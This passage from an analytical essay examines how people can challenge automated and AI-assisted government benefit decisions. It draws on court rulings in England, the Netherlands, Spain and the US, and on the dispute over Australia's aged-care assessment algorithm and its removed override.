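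English law offers another route, because it requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the Education Secretary ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. He doubted that it could select pupils in time without the teachers' help, but he had not found out whether it could. Lord Diplock concluded that the Education Secretary had not taken reasonable steps to inform himself. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the same duty should extend to the system's suitability and reliability. An official using a tool like Nevada's would then need to know, for example, that it had missed documents in testing.

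This is how Huq argues courts should apply the duty. The duty is not demanding, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had made enough inquiries. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, would prefer closer review where AI contributes significantly to a decision. English claimants may need to rely on the duty because the UK's statutory safeguards for significant automated decisions, in force since February 2026, do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

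### People also write reasons afterwards

Long before language models existed, judges signed drafts written by their clerks, and ministers signed drafts written by their departments. An official may also form a view within a minute of opening a file and only then look for findings to support it. If the law accepts her reasons, why should it reject reasons written by a model?

The comparison shows that true reasons were never guaranteed, but it is a weaker defence of signing unread drafts, because *Tickner* would rule that out whoever had written the summary. Pasquale adds that a clerk understands a case through her experience of the world, while a model only predicts the next word. That seems to be his weaker point, at least for an appellant, who mainly needs correct and complete findings. It matters more to the appellant that a tribunal can ask a clerk what she read and why she left something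 out. A model can answer the same questions, but the experiments give little reason to trust its answers.

An official who has to write reasons may also notice that she has no evidence and change her mind, whereas a language model told to justify a refusal will usually produce a justification even without evidence. A biased model can affect many more cases than a biased clerk, because one model may draft every ruling in the state.

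The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, argues that rubber-stamping, or approving a proposal without examining it, can be a reasonable way for overworked officials to reach decisions of acceptable quality at a tolerable cost. Delay also harms people, since an unemployed claimant may be unable to pay her rent while she waits. But this defence is more convincing for a first decision, which an appeal can correct, than for the appeal.

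Samaha also considers "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had really thought about their cases. He doubts the audits would work well, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to verify, and even random audits cost money.

### Checking the draft against the file

An agency can test the draft more easily than the official's state of mind. It can require every finding to cite a passage in a particular document. A simple program can confirm that the passage exists, and a person can judge whether it supports the finding. These checks would expose the invented warning letter, but someone would have to compare the transcript with the recording to find the transcription mistake.

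The agency can also check in the other direction, by listing every document and argument the claimant submitted and noting where the draft decision addresses each one. The referee can then see from any blank entries what the draft left out.

Neither check shows what drove the outcome. For that, the agency can change one thing in the file and run the case again, which it cannot do with a human official, who remembers the first version. Suppose a language model both decides the carer's claim and drafts the letter. The letter refuses her because a home-care agency says that its worker stays with her father at night. Since the output can vary between runs, a tester runs each version of the file 20 times, with these invented results:

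| File given to the model | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete file | 18 |
| Home-care agency's statement removed | 17 |
| Father's address changed to one equally far away in another district | 6 |

The statement that supposedly decided the case made almost no difference, but the district made a large one. The letter was therefore wrong about what influenced the model. The carer would have good grounds to demand a new decision, and the agency would have to examine other claims from the same district.

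If two documents prove the same fact, removing only one may not change the result even though the fact was decisive, so the tester should also remove both. Replacing a detail, as with the address, is often better than deleting it, because a gap in the file can itself affect the result. The tester also needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and the original file.

An agency can avoid the problem for some decisions. Young describes a method, developed by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into code and an ordinary program works out the answer. In the carer's case, the model could extract the hours from the documents, and the program would add them up and compare the total with 35. The letter would then show the calculation that decided the claim, although the model could still extract the wrong hours. The method does not work for open-ended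 judgements, such as whether a witness is telling the truth.

Rerunning a case shows what influenced the model, but not what the official did before she signed. A log of the files she opened gives some evidence of that. Opening the transcript doesn't prove that she considered it, but if she signed after 40 seconds without opening it, she can hardly claim to have checked the draft against the evidence.

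## What the record must contain and who may see it

A reviewer can rerun a case, or check what an official read before she signed, only if the agency kept the material needed to do so. The decision record is everything the agency keeps about one case that a reviewer would need to check or repeat the decision.

The reasons in the decision letter give the agency's justification to the person affected. The record lets someone else check whether that justification is true, so it must include material that the letter leaves out, even if it embarrasses the agency. A technical log is different because engineers keep it to find faults in the system. For the single parent whose late April wages arrived in May, a log might show that the agent requested her payroll data at 09:14 and got a reply within a second. But a reviewer needs the reply itself, with both payments and their dates. Engineers may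 also delete logs after a few weeks, long before a tribunal hears the appeal.

### What to keep when an agent proposes the decision

Suppose an agent proposed cutting the single parent's award to 500 and an official approved it. The agent made tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a payroll database. Each item in the record could support a different argument on appeal.

| Item in the record | Invented example | Argument it could support |
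|---|---|---|
| Source data, with origin and date | Payroll report of 3 June, showing two payments of 400 in May | The agency got a fact wrong |
| Version of the rule, in the statute and in the code | A reduction of 50 for every 100 earned, as in force in May | The agency misread the law or applied an old version |
| Model version and instructions | "Count every payment in the month it arrives" | The agency followed an unlawful policy |
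| Each tool call and its result | One payroll query and no request for a payslip | The agency did not make proper enquiries |
| Rejected alternatives | An unsent message asking about the second payment | The agency ignored a relevant possibility |
| The draft | The letter as the agent wrote it | The final reasons are not the original ones |
| The official's edits, with times | Opened at 14:02:10, approved unchanged at 14:02:50 | No official really considered the case |

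The AI's instructions may be the most revealing item in the record. An instruction to count every payment in the month it arrives is in effect a policy for thousands of claimants, though it appears in no statute or published guidance. An appellant who sees it can argue about the policy as well as her own payslips.

The agency should keep a copy of the data, not just a link to the database. If the employer corrects the payroll report in July, the link will show the reviewer earnings of 400, and she won't be able to see why the agent counted 800.

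The agency should keep rejected alternatives that left a trace, such as an unsent message, a second draft or a lower-ranked score, rather than rely on a language model's own list of options it "considered". A model can make such a list plausible, but the experiments on hidden hints give little reason to trust it.

A document's presence in the file also doesn't prove that it affected the result. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) describes a Dutch noise case from 2014 in which someone entered a correction that the rules did not allow for peak noise. The software automatically ignored the correction, so the error made no difference. The record should therefore show both what the system received and what it did with each input.

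Robodebt recipients had to account for income from up to five years earlier. An agency that can reopen a case after five years should keep its own record for at least as long. Longer storage exposes more private data to leaks, so the agency could restrict access once the appeal deadline has passed and delete the record when nobody can reopen the case. A complete record helps little if the agency sends the tribunal only part of it, as happened in the Dutch childcare benefits cases.

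### When a rerun gives a different answer

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) call reproducibility "crucial" in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, written for the US government. They mean that the same inputs must produce the same outputs when someone challenges a decision. They want agencies to track versions and store the parameters of trained models, which are the numbers a model learned from its data.

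Rule-based software can usually meet this standard if the agency keeps the code and the inputs. A predictive model with fixed parameters will normally give the same score again too. A language model's output is harder to reproduce. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software often picks one partly at random. Engineers can set the software to always pick the most probable word, but rounding can still differ slightly between runs, for example because the computer processes the request alongside different ones. If two words are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one is picked, and all the text after it may change too. The supplier may also have updated or withdrawn the model.

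An agent adds further sources of variation, because it takes several steps and the databases it consults may have changed. If it takes eight steps and each independently has a 97% chance of coming out the same way, the chance that the whole run repeats is 0.97⁸, or about 78%.

A reviewer can still follow the original run through its stored results without rerunning the model. She can check whether the payroll query returned two payments, whether the agent added them together, and whether 800 was the right figure to put into the rule. Ordinary software can repeat the arithmetic exactly.

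She can also run the model many times on the stored file. If it cuts the award in 11 of 20 runs and requests a payslip in the other nine, the original result depended largely on chance, so an official has good reason to decide the case afresh. If the old model no longer exists, tests on its successor are weak evidence about the original decision, but a reviewer can still work out the correct award from the source documents and the rule.

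Landau and colleagues' standard, read literally, would exclude many uses of language models, and they accept that some techniques may be incompatible with contestability. An agency could achieve most of the standard's purpose by storing every input and output and using ordinary software for the final calculation. But if the agency could not rerun the model, nobody could test whether the claimant's address had influenced the outcome.

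A successful rerun doesn't show that the decision was correct either. Robodebt's software would have produced the student's false debt of $2,275 every time.

### AERIUS: public software with hidden assumptions

The leading Dutch ruling on access concerned farm permits. Nitrogen from livestock settles on nature reserves and damages them. A national programme allowed new sources of nitrogen on the assumption that total pollution would fall, and software called AERIUS calculated how much each project would add. The case did not involve benefits or machine learning.

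An environmental group challenged permits for six farms near two peat bogs. Anyone could already use the AERIUS software on a public website, which also offered 190 fact sheets about it. But the judicial division of the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, found that decisions based on the software could be a "black box" for the people affected (Raad van State, 2017). They could not check what led to a decision, which put them in a weaker position than the government in court.

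In the dispute over cleaner barns, officials had a forecast that new barns would reduce ammonia emissions by 2.1 kilotonnes a year by 2020, but the programme counted on only 1.4 by 2021. The group argued that farmers keep old barns longer than the forecast assumed. The authority that had granted the permits replied that the gap of 0.7 kilotonnes would absorb any shortfall. Neither its documents nor the hearing revealed which data and assumptions made 0.7 enough, so the group and the judges could not test the answer.

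A larger gap concerned the fall in nitrogen expected by 2030, about four-fifths of which was to come from existing policies and other developments outside the programme. Yet the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000. The authority said it had allowed for this, but nothing in the programme or its supporting documents explained how.

The Council of State held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, on time, on their own initiative and in a suitable form. It let them fill the gaps but did not order them to release source code, which would not have explained why someone had considered a margin of 0.7 sufficient. In 2019, after a ruling from the EU Court of Justice, it held that the programme could not justify permits because its expected benefits were not certain enough in advance.

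Benhadi traces the disclosure duty to two earlier rulings on noise. In 2015, a minister admitted that an expert could not check or reproduce the noise calculations for a road scheme in Groningen from the documents provided. An expert would have needed the coordinates used in the model. The minister argued that there was too much data to attach and that the objectors could have made an appointment to see it. The Council of State disagreed, ruling that the agency should attach the data, provide it digitally if it is too bulky, or at least state in the report where people can inspect it. In 2016 the court added that letting people request data is not enough if nobody has told them they can.

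This approach would suit benefits decisions well, because the single parent should not have to guess that a payroll report exists before she can request it. But the AERIUS duty applied to named ministers "in this case", so a benefit claimant would have to persuade a court to extend it.

### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Two American disputes were closer to ordinary benefits cases. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes and some disabled people, pays for help at home. At a 2024 workshop reported in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a woman with severe physical disabilities described how hard it was to challenge decisions after Idaho's Medicaid agency automated its assessment of need.

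*K.W. v. Armstrong* began in 2012, after Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. Officials had derived the budget formula statistically from past records. The notices did not explain why a person's budget had fallen, and the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The court ordered the state to disclose the formula to the claimants' lawyers.

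Their experts found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records before building the formula, because entries were missing or implausible. They also found statistical flaws in the formula, and the state's own tests had shown unexplained differences between regions. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and breached their right to due process. He ordered the state to correct the tool.

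No claimant could have found these faults in her own file, because the file could record her needs accurately and the formula could still turn them into an unreliable budget. The formula's weights alone would not have revealed the discarded records either, so the experts needed to know how officials had built the formula.

In 2016, Arkansas began using software with fixed rules to sort disabled and elderly people into groups according to their answers to an assessment. Each group received a set number of hours of care, which nurses had previously decided using their own judgement. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. People could not find out from the nurses or the notices how the software had reached such results.

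During a lawsuit in the state courts, the claimants' lawyers questioned the people responsible for the system and learned that a contractor had installed a version that did not deal properly with diabetes. The contractor had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. In 2018 the judge stopped the state from using the method because it had not given the public proper notice of the change, not because of the coding errors. Still, those errors might have stayed hidden without the lawsuit.

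### BOSCO: the right to read the code

Poorer households in Spain can get an electricity discount called the *bono social*. A supplier enters the applicant's details into BOSCO, a rule-based government program that checks them against the legal conditions. The program returns a green or red flag, which the supplier must follow. If the flag is red because the applicant does not meet the conditions, neither she nor the supplier learns which condition she failed.

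Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the technical specification, the test results and the source code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted everything except the code. Two courts upheld the refusal. They accepted that the state owned the copyright, and that an attacker could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach connected tax and social security databases.

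The Supreme Court reversed those decisions in September 2025. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the court accepted that copyright covers BOSCO but held that it must be weighed against the public's interest in checking the program. Copyright is mainly meant to reward creators and protect their investment. That purpose matters little when a government owns the program and uses it to apply the law, not to compete in a market.

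An official report had said that releasing source code makes the security weaknesses of any application more serious. The judges counted this against the government, because if a risk common to all software justified withholding code, nobody could ever obtain it under the transparency law. They added that outside inspection can also expose weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

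The judges also rejected the argument that a description of how BOSCO works was enough. Someone who has only the ministry's description cannot verify that the code follows the law. The judges reasoned that the justification for an automated decision lies in the parameters that programmers wrote into the code. The court ordered the government to hand over the code.

Civio's *Management Report 2025* states that the foundation still did not have the code at the end of that year, despite winning its case. Civio had already told the court about two errors it had detected without the code. According to Civio, BOSCO wrongly refused widows and demanded that large families give a form of consent the rules did not require.

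The ruling is of limited help to an individual appellant. It came almost seven years after Civio's complaint to the transparency council, while a household refused the discount needs it the same winter. The court also relied on the facts that BOSCO decides on a social right without giving reasons and that no independent authority in Spain checks such programs. An agency that gave full reasons and submitted its software to an independent auditor would have a better argument for keeping the code confidential.

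Countries differ on whether an applicant can see an AI program's code. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) discuss an authority that refuses a woman a licence for a newspaper kiosk after an AI program gives a negative opinion. In France, the code would count as an administrative document to which the right of access applies. In Estonia, it would probably already be online. An Austrian applicant would have no right to code that is not in the case file, because the authority can give adequate reasons without it. However, the Austrian court must decide on the licence for itself, which improves her position.

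### Objections to opening the record

A private supplier has a stronger claim to trade secrecy than the Spanish state did, because competitors could copy its work. But the agency chose that supplier and could have made disclosure a condition of the contract. Landau and colleagues recommend that contracts require contestability and that contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. These recommendations do not help with contracts that agencies have already signed. For those, a court has to weigh the supplier's interest in secrecy against the citizen's interest in disclosure, as Wang says Chinese courts would. Wang thinks the factors a program uses and its general logic should not count as secret at all.

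Security is a good reason to withhold passwords, network addresses and details of a known weakness, but not the rule that determines someone's benefit, which an agency can usually separate from the rest. At the hearing, Civio offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision.

Agencies also fear that people will game a system they understand. This worry makes little sense for a program like BOSCO, because its conditions are public law and anyone who meets them is entitled to the discount. False documents are a problem, but keeping the code secret doesn't make them harder to forge. The worry is more serious for a fraud model. If a claimant learns that three changes of address in a year raise her score, she may stop reporting them. An agency might therefore withhold the exact weights, but it should still tell her which facts it is using against her so that she can correct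 errors, such as a change of address that never took place.

The risk to other people's privacy depends on which material the appellant wants to see. The Spanish judges noted that BOSCO's source code contains no applicants' personal data, but a case record often contains data about others. In the carer's case, the home-care agency's rota may name several clients. An official can black out those names and leave visible the nights a worker stayed with her father. If the appellant wants to compare her case with similar ones, complete anonymity is harder to guarantee, and an expert may have to make the comparison for her.

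The opposing argument, which underlies the AERIUS ruling, is that if only the agency can examine the system, it can answer any criticism with a claim nobody else can check. A margin of error then counts as "sufficient" because an official says so. Judges who also cannot see the material may end up trusting the agency, even if they consider themselves neutral.

Several options lie between publication and secrecy. The Spanish judges mentioned a ban on sharing the code and a signed promise to use it only for a limited purpose. A court could appoint an expert to inspect the system and report on specific questions. A judge could also examine the material privately and decide what the appellant may see, much as EU law requires when a company withholds the logic of an automated decision as a trade secret.

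Inspection by an expert is probably the best of these when the supplier has a real secret. But the expert's fee may exceed the sum in dispute, so a court should use one report for many appeals about the same system. The expert also doesn't know the appellant's life, and the appellant may be the only person who can see that a category such as "lives with relatives" does not fit her household. She should therefore be able to question the expert and comment on the report. She should still see the data about her own case, because she needs it to answer the decision and it reveals little about the supplier's methods.

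### Code, test run or case data?

For most appellants, the data about their own case are the most useful. The single parent needs the payroll report with the two dates. She could read every line of the benefit software and find no mistake, because it correctly applied the rule to the wrong earnings.

A test run is better when she suspects that the program misstates the law. In the carer example, the code requires 35 hours of care in every week, but the statute requires only a 35-hour average. A tester can enter 30 hours for one week and 40 for the next. The average is 35, so a refusal reveals the error. Nobody has to read the code, and a tribunal can understand the result without an expert. The agency should run the test on a copy of the system with the version of the rules that was used in her case, since it may have corrected the live system.

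But a tester has to know what to try, and just 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million combinations of answers. The mistake over cerebral palsy in Arkansas would appear only in tests that included that diagnosis. Someone who reads the code can find a faulty branch that no tester thought of and work out who else it affects. Source code is therefore most valuable for rule-based systems and for challenges on behalf of many people, though usually only an expert can use it.

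Source code is much less useful for a predictive model. The code that trained the model may be a standard program that thousands of organisations use, while the behaviour that matters comes from the training data and the learned parameters. As Idaho's claimants found, the important questions are which records officials included and left out, and how well the resulting model worked in tests. Someone appealing an individual decision would learn more from correcting an input and running the model again.

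The instructions given to a language model are usually in ordinary language, so a claimant who reads "Count every payment in the month it arrives" can see for herself why she is missing 200. A reader can learn almost nothing about one case from the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers.

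## The official's power to depart from the AI's proposal

An override is the power to replace the system's proposal with a different decision. If the law gives no official this power, a reviewer may find a mistake in the record and still be unable to correct the result. Some officials only enter data, while others can approve or reject the result but cannot substitute a better one.

Suppose a formula assigns older people a class of home care by adding up points for their answers to questions. A widow whose daughter washes and dresses her gets class 3 but needs class 5. What an official can do for her depends on what went wrong.

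| What is wrong | Official who enters data | Official who approves | Official with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form says she walks unaided, but she cannot | Corrects the answer | Sends the form back | Corrects the answer |
| Her daughter moves abroad next month, and no question covers this | Writes a note that the formula ignores | Withholds approval, but cannot award class 5 | Awards class 5 |
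| The answers are right, but the formula gives too few points for her illness | Can do nothing | Withholds approval, but cannot award class 5 | Awards class 5 |

### From an interview to a funding class

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much subsidised care an older person can receive under Support at Home, the national home-care programme. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. It applies fixed rules to each case, although some of its weights come from a statistical analysis of past assessments, much like Idaho's budget formula.

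The process starts with an interview, which can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex. Officials told a Senate inquiry that about 24% of assessments took place by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support*. The assessor enters the answers and, where relevant, uses one or more of 11 established clinical tests.

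The algorithm then calculates a class in three layers, as officials explain in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's internal papers, *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The first layer covers what the person can do for herself, and the second covers how far existing help meets her needs. The third adds "compounding factors" that make her care more complex than that of similar people. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money.

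Assessors can also write free-text notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials told the inquiry that the notes help an assessor draw up a support plan once the funding level is known. A note about the widow's daughter could therefore change the advice the widow gets but not her class.

An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if the delegate could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, replied that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers are "an accurate representation of the individual". By her account, nobody decides whether the class suits the person. The majority in Pintarich's case might have doubted that setting the class involved a decision, but the department accepts that classifications are reviewable decisions under the Aged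 Care Act 2024.

The delegate's check is most useful when someone else carried out the interview. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) includes a home screen for staff who hold both the assessor and delegate roles, though this does not mean that they approve their own assessments.

### How assessors lost the override

In a small 2022 trial with actors playing older people, assessors could override the tool. In a larger trial that began in April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 real assessments, and the department used the data to build its classification system.

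Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data from the larger trial, mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before its results determined anyone's funding. It did not examine whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The data also contained few results to learn from for some tests. For example, fewer than 3% of assessments included the depression scale, probably because few people met the criteria for using it.

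Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The change took effect on 1 November 2025, together with the new act and Support at Home. The department released the revised assessment manual only the day before. In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, it said the manual had "clarified" when assessors could override the algorithm.

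The override function stayed in the software, but assessors could use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could not use it to move someone from class 3 to class 4. The department justified the restriction on the grounds that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each class and does not allow assessors to depart from them. It also planned to monitor how often each organisation used the override.

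That reason may have a weakness. In an internal email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that the Rules spell out the first two layers but not the equations in the third. Someone who read only the Rules could not work out her own class. Unless the Rules adopt the equations in some other way, an appellant might argue that the equations do not bind the delegate. The official also wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". But experts would need to see the algorithm to examine it, and the department published no information about it until 6 October 2026.

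### What a person can do about a wrong class

The main remedy is internal review. My Aged Care's *Request for an Internal Review of a Decision Form* gives people 28 days to apply, starting from the date they learn of the decision. A registered supporter can also apply at the person's request. The reviewer can uphold, change or replace the decision, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviewing decisions*.

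A delegate who finds an error can ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision. Someone who notices a wrong answer on day 35 has probably lost her right to demand a review, but a delegate could still choose to ask for a correction. Since 29 June 2026 a person has also been able to send her assessment back to the assessor if it contains a clear input error, according to SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'*.

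By the Senate hearing in April 2026, the department had received about 800 requests for internal review of assessment organisations' decisions under the new act. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24 of those (13%). Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* later reported 989 requests, of which the department had finalised 606 by early June.

| Outcome of the 606 finalised requests | Number |
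|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Applicant had no legal standing | 102 |
| No outcome reported | 65 |

The department changed 22% of the decisions in finalised cases. It changed 59% of the 224 decisions it is known to have either affirmed or changed. Even if it affirmed all 65 decisions with no reported outcome, that share would be 46%.

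Ministers have preferred to compare the requests with all assessments. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said that "less than half a per cent" of 180,000 assessments had led to a request, as Aged Care Insite reported. The health minister, Mark Butler, called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small". But in 2024–25 there were more than 200,000 assessments and only 170 requests by Liao's count, or 178 by SBS News'. If those totals are comparable, the rate of requests rose about fivefold, from under 0.09% to about 0.44%.

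These figures don't measure the error rate, because many people with a wrong class may never ask for a review. A review typically takes 90 days, which is a long time for someone who is frail. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, gave what he called a "conservative" estimate that the tool's error rate was within 1%. At exactly 1%, 180,000 assessments would include 1,800 wrong results, almost twice the number of review requests. He said that at the top of the scale, someone classed one level too low gets four fewer hours of care a week.

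The algorithm may also assign the right class but the wrong priority, and an override that covers only the class would not correct that. John Wilson, who was 91, received a package of $58,000 a year, more than his family had expected. But the algorithm rated him a low priority, and his family learned that he would have to wait ten months. His daughter wrote to the minister several times, and the family spent $2,000 on a ramp and a fall monitor. He died in late April 2026, three weeks before the funding arrived.

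### Is review empty if the formula stays the same?

A reviewer who must put the same answers through the same formula will get the same class. The review then checks only the software's arithmetic, which is the part least likely to be wrong. The Rules that bind the delegate presumably bind the reviewer too, so neither can award the widow class 5 just because she needs it.

A reviewer can, however, change the answers, and one corrected answer may move a person into another class. An older person may, for example, have played down her difficulties on the telephone. The department has blamed assessors' inputs for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The 132 changed decisions also show that review under the new act can alter an outcome, although the totals do not show how many of the changes came from corrected answers.

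But correcting the answers solves only the first of the widow's three problems. If no question covers her daughter's move, or the formula gives too few points for her illness, there is no wrong answer to correct. People with motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly, were in this position. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to identify rapidly deteriorating cases as urgent. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease, which would probably have been unnecessary if more accurate answers had been enough.

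Letting officials change only the answers also tempts them to record false ones. An assessor who is sure that the widow needs class 5 might record a worse disability than she has. The widow would get the right care, but the delegate would be certifying an untrue description of her. The formula would also appear to have worked in the department's data, so the department would learn nothing about its fault. With an override, the assessor could leave the answers as they are and state why the result is wrong. The department's software already prompts for a reason whenever someone uses the override function.

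In mid-2026 the department added a way to edit answers after an assessment, but an expert criticised the change for avoiding the deeper questions about the tool, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Susan Kurrle, president of the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine, told SBS News that some staff had resigned because they felt results were wrong and they could do nothing about it.

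### The government's case for a fixed formula

The government removed the override because it thought assessors' judgements varied too much. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs could receive "vastly different outcomes", depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20–25% of approved home care packages were at level four, the highest, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had been given more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent package funds.

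The argument for a fixed formula is serious because such a formula guarantees that the same answers produce the same class. If officials can depart from it, people with articulate families may persuade them more often than others do. The budget is also limited, so a generous assessor in one town may lengthen the wait for someone elsewhere.

However, the figures do not show how much of the variation the assessors caused. Some areas may have had older or sicker applicants, and people may have left money unspent because they could not find a provider. The formula also guarantees equal treatment only after the assessor has entered the answers, so two assessors may still score the same person differently. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them.

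Treating like cases alike also depends on which differences count. If the widow and a woman whose daughter is staying gave the same answers, they would be put in the same class, even though the widow is about to lose her main source of help.

A limited override could keep much of the consistency. The law could require the assessor to identify what the formula missed, a second clinician to agree, and the department to publish override rates by region so that unusual rates are visible. If assessors overrode 3% of results, the other 97% would still follow the formula. The override would help only if assessors noticed wrong results, which is uncertain.

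### The Ombudsman's findings and the planned exception

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026 and published its report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. These covered review, clear explanations, the publication of business rules and algorithms, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

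The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". This fits with the official's email of a year earlier, because even a simple formula is a black box to people who cannot see it. The Ombudsman welcomed the department's release of 6 October, but could not yet tell whether it was detailed enough for independent specialists to repeat the tool's calculations.

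In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had already told the Senate that nobody was consulted on the final algorithm. The Ombudsman's findings concern how the department ran the system, as it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

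Its main recommendation was a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. Liao reports that under that process assessors can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding.

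The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. How much this helps will depend on what counts as exceptional. The widow's situation is not unusual, since carers often move away or fall ill. If the formula underrates everyone with a common illness, none of them is an exception. The Ombudsman's test would suit such people better because its criterion is whether the result is right for the person, not whether her case is rare. Limiting review to exceptional circumstances, however, protects the budget and the consistency that the government wanted from the tool.

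In June 2026 the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill that would let qualified aged care assessors change the tool's result, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). Liao writes that it would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since 1 November 2025 seek a reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. On 19 August the Senate backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool (People with Disability Australia, *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments*), though such a motion does not change the law.

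In an interim report in November, a parliamentary committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately. The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets classes and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027.

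### When software exercises the discretion

The National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for disabled Australians. It is moving towards computer-guided planning tools that generate a person's budget after a needs assessment, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. While the aged-care law replaced officials' discretion with fixed criteria, the 2026 bill on the disability scheme, as introduced, kept discretionary and evaluative decisions in the law and allowed a computer to make them. It also replaced ordinary internal review of these decisions with a power for the head of the agency to intervene.

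SBS News reported on 17 August 2026 that the Senate would probably pass the bill that week with the opposition's support (*NDIS reforms set to become law, but advocates say cuts*). It is not clear whether the automation clauses became law in their original form.

An applicant would find a computer's discretionary decision harder to contest than a misclassification under fixed criteria. Under fixed criteria, she can try to show that she meets them. But if the legal test is whether a support is reasonable for her, and the software decides this by comparing the support's cost with what similar people receive, she could prove every fact about herself and still not show that the software broke a rule. Software that applies the same comparison to everyone also isn't open to exceptions, as Sales expects an official with discretion to be, unless its designers make it refer unusual cases to a person.

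That makes human reconsideration more important, but the original bill made it less certain. Internal review gives an applicant the right to have an official reconsider her case if she applies properly and on time. With a power to intervene, the agency's head can usually choose which cases to look at. If 10,000 people asked for help and the head's office had time for 500, the other 9,500 might get no reconsideration from the agency, however strong their cases were.

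The advantage of such a power is that the head of the agency could correct a fault for thousands of people without waiting for each of them to apply. But an agency can have that power and still offer ordinary internal review.

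## Whether human reviewers notice the AI's errors

An override corrects a wrong decision only if the official notices that it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that all of them assumed officials could notice such errors. It concluded that the evidence suggested otherwise. Later experiments have had more mixed results.

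### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An official makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong proposal, for example by cutting the single parent's award to 500 with the two May payments in front of her. If the software omits a supplement for a disabled child and she misses it too, she makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a correct proposal.

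People may also accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this "selective adherence" and for automation bias in three experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

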